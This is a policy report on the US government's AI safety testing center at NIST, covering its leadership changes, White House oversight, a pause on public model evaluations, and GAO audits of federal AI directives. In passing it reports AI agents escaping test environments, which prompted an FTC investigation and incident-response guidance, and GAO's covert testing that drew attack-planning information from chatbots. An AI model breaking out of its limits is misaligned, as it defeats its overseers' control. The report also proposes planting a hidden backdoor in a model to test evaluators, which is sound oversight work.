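Fall had a more traditional government career. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. He resigned on July 20 after about three months. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) found no public explanation. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). But when Commerce announced Fall as "the next Director" in April, it did not call the job temporary.

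NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the center. He had already spent weeks assessing candidates, and Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it still had not done so in November. Raman can probably settle some matters faster than Fall could, since NIST's lawyers and finance staff already work for him. But he also runs NIST, which has about 2,800 employees, roughly 1% of them at the center. While NIST prepared its fiscal 2028 budget request that summer, the center had nobody whose main job was to argue for its share.

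### Who gives the orders

The center's director formally reports to NIST's director, who reports to the Secretary of Commerce. In about April, Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the center, according to an article in The Information that Reuters relayed on October 12. The article also said that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the center's leadership needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI.

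On November 8, ABC News carried an Associated Press report in which two former government officials said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article does not name. This could be the October plan taking effect or a looser substitute for it. The administration has not publicly confirmed that the three officials moved.

When one agency formally lends staff to another, the two usually agree in writing on who pays and how long the loan lasts. An informal arrangement leaves those questions open. At IFP's rate, three employees cost about $1.05 million a year, more than a tenth of the center's appropriation. If they work mainly for Kratsios and Cairncross but stay on NIST's payroll, the center will be paying for people it can no longer fully use. It is also unclear whose instructions they should follow if Raman wants to release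 a report and the White House does not.

No law protects the center's independence, though the Associated Press calls it an independent division of Commerce. The White House therefore probably does not need new legal powers to manage the center's work.

### What the White House stopped

In May 2026 Commerce took down a section of its website about the center's new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer. The department had announced the agreements that same month, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described them as a sharp change from the White House's earlier hands-off approach.

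On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts. The Gizmodo article names only one of those officials, Cairncross. The exact date of the instruction is not public. The pause was to last while agencies carried out Trump's executive order of June 2, which set up classified testing of models' hacking abilities. The center could still test models and share the results inside the government.

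The reported reason was concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, but told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. Some officials thought the June order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

Security is a reasonable argument for a short pause. An attacker could learn from a detailed report on hacking which model to use and which safeguards fail, and the agencies needed time to decide what to classify. But Britain's institute tests similar abilities and still publishes many of its results. The pause was also supposed to cover the time agencies spent setting up the new tests, so the argument became weaker after August 3, when a White House official said the tests were final. The administration has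 not announced an end to the pause.

### What the center published anyway

The center released two model evaluations after the Journal's report. CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17, nine days after finishing it. On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint hacking tests of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and they updated the tests on August 12. The instruction therefore either allowed exceptions from the start or became looser within six weeks.

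Both reports were relatively easy for the administration to allow because the center could publish them without revealing anything an American company had shared in confidence, and the results showed the best American models ahead. The center's emphasis on Chinese models began before the pause. It had not published a separate report on an American model since 2024, so the pause cannot explain why those reports were missing before June.

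NIST's online news list showed no newer model evaluation as of early December. The list is incomplete, since it omits the GLM-5.2 assessment, but it supports the Associated Press's account of a halt. The center continued to publish guidance. On October 16 it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for companies whose AI agents break out of their limits during training or testing. In November it released a draft guide to measuring uplift, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026).

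The center still publishes advice on how to test AI and handle accidents, and some results reach the public through partners, as with Scale AI's DualChem tests in October. The statement that it has "stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad, but the center appears to have released no findings of its own about particular models since the summer.

The center may also have narrowed what it says about Chinese models. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that the center had dropped findings on censorship and propaganda. The summary of its GLM-5.2 assessment has no such findings, although the center had tested Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship the previous year. The AI Action Plan asks the center to publish this research only "as appropriate", so omitting the findings does not violate the plan. But fear of cyberattacks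 or biological weapons is a poor reason to withhold them, because knowing that a model repeats Communist Party talking points would not help an attacker.

### Two letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26. Budd supported the NSA's role in testing but asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". Neither official has publicly answered him. The GLM-5.2 report came out three weeks after his letter, but there is no evidence that the letter caused its release.

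Khanna wrote to Lutnick on August 13, asking for more specific answers by September 1. He asked why the White House had ousted Burns and Fall, why the center had removed documents about its testing agreements, and who or what justified blocking its reports. He also asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda. Commerce calls Fall's departure a resignation. No answer from Lutnick has become public.

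### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced another group with a say over AI policy, the Super Intelligence Force. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the director of OPM. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also take part, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

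The Force's job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. Stan notes that it had no statutory authority or budget when Trump announced it. In November the White House said Trump had formally established it, but a president cannot appropriate money that way. The Force has to rely on the staff, money and legal powers of its members' agencies, so it adds no testers or funds to the center.

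It could still help the center through Kupor. If he used OPM's control over senior posts and critical position pay in the center's favor, NIST could make better offers to a few experts. NIST would still have to pay their salaries from its own budget.

Ferguson's membership could make the center's work harder. He has opened an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing nonprofit METR over AI agents that escaped from test environments. Because NIST has no enforcement powers, the two companies take less risk when they show the center their models. If they believe the center's findings will reach Ferguson, they may share less.

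The Force may also create work for the center. In September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump, and the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. The center would be an obvious choice to do the monitoring, but it would need more staff.

None of the four leaders runs Commerce, NIST or either of the White House offices involved in managing the center. Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross and now Clayton all have some claim to direct or coordinate the center's work. Adding supervisors may not solve the coordination problems that the White House cited as its reason for moving the center's officials.

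### Influence or control

Supporters argue that closer ties could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding, ABC News reports. The center has lacked influence, and its tests apparently had little effect on Commerce's decision to block Anthropic's models. A direct line to Kratsios might help it get results to officials before they act and get faster cooperation from the NSA and other agencies.

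Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress the office's findings to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that the administration's openness to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight of AI. The office's small size is another problem. If three senior people leave a staff of 20 to 30, the office loses much of the experience it needs to design tests and catch mistakes, and its acting director has little time to replace that experience.

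Both outcomes can occur together, because an official who sees results early can use them and also withhold them. The table lists evidence that would help show which effect is stronger.

| What to look for | Closer ties are helping | Closer ties are doing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports | Reports resume and include results that embarrass American companies | Only reports that favor American models appear |
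| Edits to drafts | Officials remove details that would help an attacker | Officials soften conclusions or drop whole topics |
| Money | The White House presses Congress for a larger budget | The budget stays flat and the center pays staff who work elsewhere |
| Senior staff | NIST fills the jobs of those who move | The jobs stay empty and more people leave |
| Decisions about models | Officials consult the center's tests first and sometimes change course | Officials decide without them |

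A lack of public reports would not by itself prove political pressure, since officials would also keep results private for legitimate security reasons. Comparing the center's published scores with Britain's results for the same models would be more useful. If the center's scores were consistently more favorable to American companies and the test set-ups did not explain the difference, political pressure would become a more likely explanation.

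So far, there is better evidence that the White House controls the center than that the center benefits from its involvement. The White House reportedly removed one director because of his former employer, and Cairncross helped stop the center's reports about two months after Lutnick invited him to co-manage it. The October guidance with the NSA and CISA is a sign that the three agencies are cooperating, although they probably began writing it before the reported move. The administration asked Congress for a larger budget for the center, but probably prepared that request before the White House began co-managing it. The administration's November list of stopgap exceptions reportedly left the center out.

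The most direct evidence would be drafts of unpublished reports and officials' instructions about them. Outsiders cannot see these, but Commerce's inspector general or GAO could ask for them.

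## Government Accountability Office audits of AI directives

GAO has published several reports since 2023 on how agencies carry out laws and presidential orders about AI. In September 2024 it found that agencies had fully met all 13 requirements it checked, seven of which were about recruiting AI specialists. GAO based its ratings on whether offices had held meetings and issued documents, not on how many experts they hired or kept, so the ratings don't show whether the government had enough experts.

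Neither GAO nor the Commerce Department's inspector general, the department's independent internal auditor, appears to have published an audit of the center itself.

### How an audit works

Congress can order an audit in a law or in the report that accompanies a bill. Individual members can also request one, as they did for GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026), which is about how agencies buy AI. GAO can start an audit without a request under its own legal authority, as it did for its 2024 and 2025 reports on AI requirements.

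The auditors then choose which requirements to check, because a long order may contain more than they can examine. They collect documents, interview officials and compare the evidence with the wording of each requirement. In 2024 GAO rated a requirement fully implemented if an agency's evidence satisfied all of it, partially implemented if it satisfied some, and not implemented if it satisfied none.

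GAO sends the agencies a draft of its report before publication. They can correct errors and accept or reject each recommendation, and GAO reports their replies. GAO then lists each recommendation as open until the agency shows that it has acted or GAO decides that the agency won't act. Federal law gives the agency 180 days to tell Congress what it has done.

The 2024 audit took eight months and the 2025 review took ten. AI companies can release several new models in that time, so an audit would partly describe tests the center no longer used.

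GAO cannot compel an agency to act, fine officials or withhold money, so it relies on publicity and on Congress. It can sue for records but almost never does. Bracken reported in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026) that during an 18-month audit of how DOGE handled data, four agencies gave GAO incomplete information and two did not engage at all. One of the four was the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department. The audit left GAO unsure whether the agencies had protected the public's data.

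### The 35 recommendations of 2023

GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) covered 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, about 200 of them in operation. The auditors compared each agency's list with the federal instructions for compiling it and found problems in 15 of the 20. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

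GAO also checked whether agencies had met selected requirements from executive orders, a law and OMB guidance. Ten agencies had met every requirement specific to them, 12 had met only some, and one was exempt. Commerce had completed its main government-wide task, a plan for developing technical standards for AI.

The audit ended with 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. The table groups them by subject.

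| Subject | Recommendations | Implemented by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct the list of AI uses | 15 | 0 |
| Plan to bring AI systems into line with a 2020 order or retire them | 10 | 0 |
| Review the agency's legal powers over AI and send OMB a plan | 4 | 1 |
| Government-wide duties of OMB, OPM and the White House science office | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 35 | 4 |

Agencies had implemented four of the audit's 35 recommendations by August 2024 and no more by July 2025. GAO's web page for the audit lists the other 31 as open, although its notes on them date from 2024. GAO generally aims for agencies to implement 80 percent of its recommendations within four years, which for this audit would mean 28 by December 2027.

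Ten of the 19 agencies accepted their recommendations in full and only two rejected one, so disagreement does not explain the slow progress. The count of 31 may also overstate the work remaining. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its list of AI uses but did not give GAO a copy to check. Another recommendation is for the U.S. Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration has since dismantled.

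A recommendation's closed status can also mislead. In July 2024, GAO closed its recommendation that OMB publish a schedule for its AI guidance because President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI already listed actions and deadlines for OMB. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but GAO still counted the recommendation among the four that agencies had implemented.

The open recommendation that matters most for staffing is addressed to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). A 2020 law required OPM to create or update an official job category for AI work, estimate how many such jobs each agency has, and forecast those numbers two and five years ahead. By May 2024, OPM had made the estimate and the forecast but had not created or updated the category.

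The missing category makes AI specialists hard to count. The center has hired testers as IT specialists and computer scientists, so federal personnel data may not distinguish someone who tests frontier models from someone who maintains an office network. To count the government's AI evaluators, an auditor would have to ask each agency separately.

Two of the 35 recommendations were for Commerce. The department agreed to complete its list of AI uses by September 2024 and to plan by December how it would fix or retire systems that did not comply with the 2020 order. GAO's page shows neither as finished. Both concern AI that Commerce itself uses, so completing them would not help the center test a company's model.

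### How agencies scored 13 out of 13

Biden's 2023 order contained more than 100 requirements. For its 2024 audit, GAO chose 13 that affected the whole government, had a clear deliverable and were due within 150 days, by the end of March 2024. These 13 came from the parts of the order on managing the government's own AI, recruiting AI talent and coordinating the work.

Each criterion is reasonable, since auditors cannot fairly rate a task that is not yet due or has no clear end. But together the criteria favored tasks that an office could finish quickly by holding a meeting or writing a memo. They also left out the order's section on safety and security, which contained the tasks closest to the center's work. In that section, Biden had told Commerce to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests and had told NIST to write testing guidelines.

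One of the 13 requirements was to establish a White House AI Council to coordinate agencies' AI policies. GAO rated this requirement fully implemented because the White House had established the council when Biden issued the order. Officials told the auditors that the council met every four to six weeks. The rating did not depend on what the council decided or whether agencies followed its decisions.

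Another requirement was for OPM to issue guidance on using existing pay rules to recruit AI specialists. OPM did this in a memo on February 27, 2024, which covered bonuses, student loan repayment and critical position pay. GAO rated the requirement fully implemented, and that rating did not depend on whether any agency then raised salaries.

The evidence was thinner for three of the other requirements, but GAO gave them the full rating because its scale measured completion rather than punctuality or quality. A board that approves loans for government technology had to "consider" giving priority to AI projects. As evidence, GAO accepted the board's call for proposals and officials' statements that members had considered this verbally at two meetings in November 2023. OMB had released its updated instructions on listing AI uses only as a draft. The General Services Administration had to issue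 a framework for approving AI cloud services by January 2024 but didn't finish it until June 27.

GAO was open about the low standard behind its ratings. It defined the ratings and claimed only that the completed steps left agencies "better positioned" to hire and coordinate. It also reported officials' early figures for the AI talent surge but did not base its ratings on them. The low standard came mainly from Biden's order. The order asked OPM for guidance on pay, so OPM complied by issuing guidance.

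Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, four months after GAO published its ratings. Some of the order's results outlasted it. OPM's permission for agencies to hire AI specialists directly was due to run through 2028 unless OPM withdrew it, and OMB told agencies in April 2025 to keep a council of chief AI officers. But Trump also froze most civilian hiring on the day he rescinded the order, so an agency could have the authority to hire AI specialists quickly and still be unable to hire any.

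OPM's case shows that the ratings were a poor guide to an agency's later condition. It had earned four of the 13 full ratings on its own. In October 2026, however, its inspector general named staffing losses as one of its top management problems, according to Federal News Network's *OPM staffing losses are still straining agency operations, watchdog finds* (2026).

### The 94 requirements of 2025

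GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) lists 94 government-wide AI requirements still in force in July 2025, drawn from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memos. Fifteen were for OMB, nine for the White House science office (OSTP), and ten for Commerce and an advisory committee it appoints. GAO did not assess whether agencies had met the requirements.

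GAO's total of 94 requirements is a poor measure of how much oversight the government carries out. One of them is to advise a defunct national council on American workers. GAO kept the requirement on the list because the order that imposed it is still in effect.

GAO also described ten oversight and advisory groups, up from seven in its 2024 report, because it changed which groups it counted. The new list leaves out the White House AI Council and adds four groups established between 1976 and 2019, including OSTP.

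The center is not one of the ten groups. Its main duties come from Lutnick's June 2025 announcement and the AI Action Plan, and GAO took none of its 94 requirements from either. Agencies could therefore meet all 94 requirements even if the center tested no models.

At least one of the requirements concerns capacity. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress told NIST's director to support AI by expanding the agency's capabilities, "including scientific staff and research infrastructure". The law sets no numerical target or deadline, so an auditor would have no agreed standard for judging compliance. NIST lost about 17 percent of its employees in 2025 but expected its AI program to grow in 2026, so the agency and a critic could disagree about whether it was complying.

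### Why a Stanford study found much less compliance

In December 2022, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University had reached a much bleaker conclusion in *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, which examined Trump's AI orders of 2019 and 2020 and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Using public records, they could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. Roughly half or more of the agencies had not published a list of their AI uses, and 88 percent of the agencies they examined had not published a plan describing their legal powers over AI.

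The Stanford researchers counted only what they could find in public, so they could not distinguish a plan that an agency had sent privately to OMB from one that nobody had written. GAO could use internal documents and officials' accounts. For the first meeting of the chief AI officers' council, for example, it cited an invitation that OMB had provided.

They also differed in what they checked, so their results could differ and still all be accurate. Suppose an order contains 100 tasks, and agencies finish 60 but publish evidence of only 38. Researchers who rely on public records will report that 38 percent were completed, while auditors with access to internal records will report 60 percent. Auditors who check only 13 short, clearly defined tasks may well find that agencies finished all of them.

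GAO's 2023 audit is a useful check on the Stanford study because it covered many of the same directives and the auditors could question the agencies. It found that ten of 23 agencies had met all their own requirements, which is much closer to Stanford's result than to 13 out of 13. GAO and Stanford therefore disagree less than it appears from their best-known numbers. The earlier directives gave duties to dozens of agencies, many of which had little reason to hurry, while most of the 13 tasks went to a few central offices that were already working on Biden's AI policy.

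The Stanford figure of 88 percent may also be too high, because its total may have included agencies that did not have to write plans about their legal powers over AI. OSTP had not told agencies which of them had to write these plans, so outside researchers could not be sure. GAO recommended that OSTP send agencies a list, and OSTP disagreed. GAO asked only four departments to write the missing plans.

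Lawrence and her colleagues saw the missing documents as a sign that agencies lacked leadership, money and technical staff. That is plausible, but whether an agency has produced a document is weak evidence of its capacity. Agencies with excellent engineers may still neglect paperwork, and a consultant can write an AI strategy for an agency that has no engineers.

### Audits published in 2026

Most AI audits in 2026 again examined agencies' own use of AI. In the procurement report, GAO noted that agencies' reported use of AI had more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, and advised them to record what they learned from buying it. GAO's *Uses and Risks for Small Business Contracting and Innovation Research* (2026) found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently reported how it used AI. Executive Gov reported that the Agriculture Department's inspector general found the department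 had missed deadlines for AI governance.

These audits can protect people whose benefits or personal data an agency handles with AI. But an agency that uses a chatbot safely may still be unable to test whether an unreleased model could help someone develop biological weapons, because that testing takes different staff and equipment.

GAO departed from its usual practice in 2026 by testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok itself. It obtained information from all four that could help an attacker, according to *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). GAO was examining the companies' safeguards, so the results do not show how well any federal agency can test a model.

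Commerce's Office of Inspector General (OIG) has also treated AI mainly as something the department uses. Its summary of the department's main challenges for fiscal 2026 discussed safety and privacy for people who use the department's AI, and called NIST's buildings outdated and dilapidated. Commerce OIG's *Audits and Evaluations* lists a September 2026 audit of how NIST assessed applicants for semiconductor subsidies, but nothing on the center between then and mid-November.

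The inspector general's most relevant work on NIST is an audit of the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of known software flaws that security teams use to decide what to fix first. *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST was struggling with a growing backlog of flaws to process and lacked a sustainable way to manage the database. The auditors found weaknesses in planning, processing and coordination, and NIST has begun reforms.

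That audit examined whether NIST had the capacity to keep up with its work. Neither the database nor the center controls how much work arrives. Software makers and researchers keep reporting flaws, and AI companies keep releasing models. Outsiders could see that NIST was falling behind on the database because its backlog is public, but the center has no public list of models it wanted to test and could not.

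### An audit that counted staff

The best example of a capacity audit in AI concerns the Pentagon's Responsible AI program, which is meant to make military AI safe and trustworthy. By February 2026, the office leading the program had filled only three of its ten authorized positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The Defense Department had given the program ambitious goals, including 64 lines of work in a 2022 plan.

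The Pentagon also had a council to coordinate this work. Under GAO's 2024 test, convening such a council would have been enough for a full rating. But this one did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and had no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had run into problems during those months that collaboration would have helped solve.

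In *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026), GAO recommended that the Pentagon set roles and a meeting schedule for the council and address the program's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier AI recommendations, a step auditors generally take when an agency has agreed to act but hasn't done so.

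This audit's count of three filled positions out of ten does not show whether the three people were good at their jobs or whether ten would have been enough. The Pentagon also had trouble with the more basic task of identifying its AI workforce, which it must do before it can plan for that workforce reliably. GAO found in *Actions Needed to Improve DOD's Workforce Management* (2023) that the department had not assigned anyone to finish identifying these workers and had no timeline for doing so.

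### What an audit of the center would measure

A compliance audit compares what an agency did with what a directive required, while a capacity audit would compare the center's staff, money and tools with its assigned work. The table gives examples of the difference.

| Subject | Compliance question | Capacity question |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Did OPM issue guidance on pay for AI specialists? | How many of the center's approved jobs has NIST filled, how long did each take, and why did candidates turn down offers? |
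| Retention | Does NIST have a plan for keeping its staff? | How long do testers stay, and how much of the work stops when one leaves? |
| Outside help | Has the TRAINS task force met? | How often did other agencies provide the experts the center asked for, and how quickly? |
| Testing | Did the center publish a guide to evaluations? | What share of major new models did it test before release, and how many days did each test take? |
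| Influence | Did the center send its results to officials? | Did officials have the results before they made a decision? |

NIST should already have most of the records needed to answer these questions. Its personnel files show when a job opened and when someone started. The center must also have files on the more than 40 evaluations it had completed by May 2026. The published GLM-5.2 assessment took 14 working days, but that is only one case. If most evaluations took six weeks, the center would usually miss the 30-day window for early access under Trump's June 2026 order.

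An auditor would need to check the quality of tests as well as their number, because a small staff can complete many tests by making each one shallow. NIST's program for accrediting laboratories already checks quality by giving a laboratory a sample whose properties the organizers know and judging how close its measurements come. GAO could similarly ask outside experts to prepare a model with a hidden backdoor and see whether the center's testers find it, how long they take, and what they would have needed in order to do better.

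Congress has asked for comparable staffing data in at least one other AI program. The National Science Foundation must report every year on graduates of a federal AI scholarship program, including their pay, how long they took to find a government job and how long they stayed. The pending House bill to authorize the center would require a yearly report on its staffing gaps, which would give auditors a starting point.

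On November 4, 2026, Commerce's inspector general also published an evaluation of how staffing affected the response to dangerous weather by the National Weather Service, which is part of the department. A similar evaluation of the center could identify which tests the staff postponed, shortened or dropped for lack of people.

GAO would also need auditors who understand AI evaluations. Its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 includes hiring AI experts, according to *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026). GAO will compete with AI companies and the center for these experts.

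Access could be a bigger obstacle than expertise. Much of the center's work involves company secrets or classified information, so GAO might have to give Congress its most useful findings in private. It would also need to question the White House about the pause in publication and the center's reporting lines. OMB and OSTP, which Kratsios runs, both declined to meet GAO's auditors for the 2025 review, though OSTP sent written comments.
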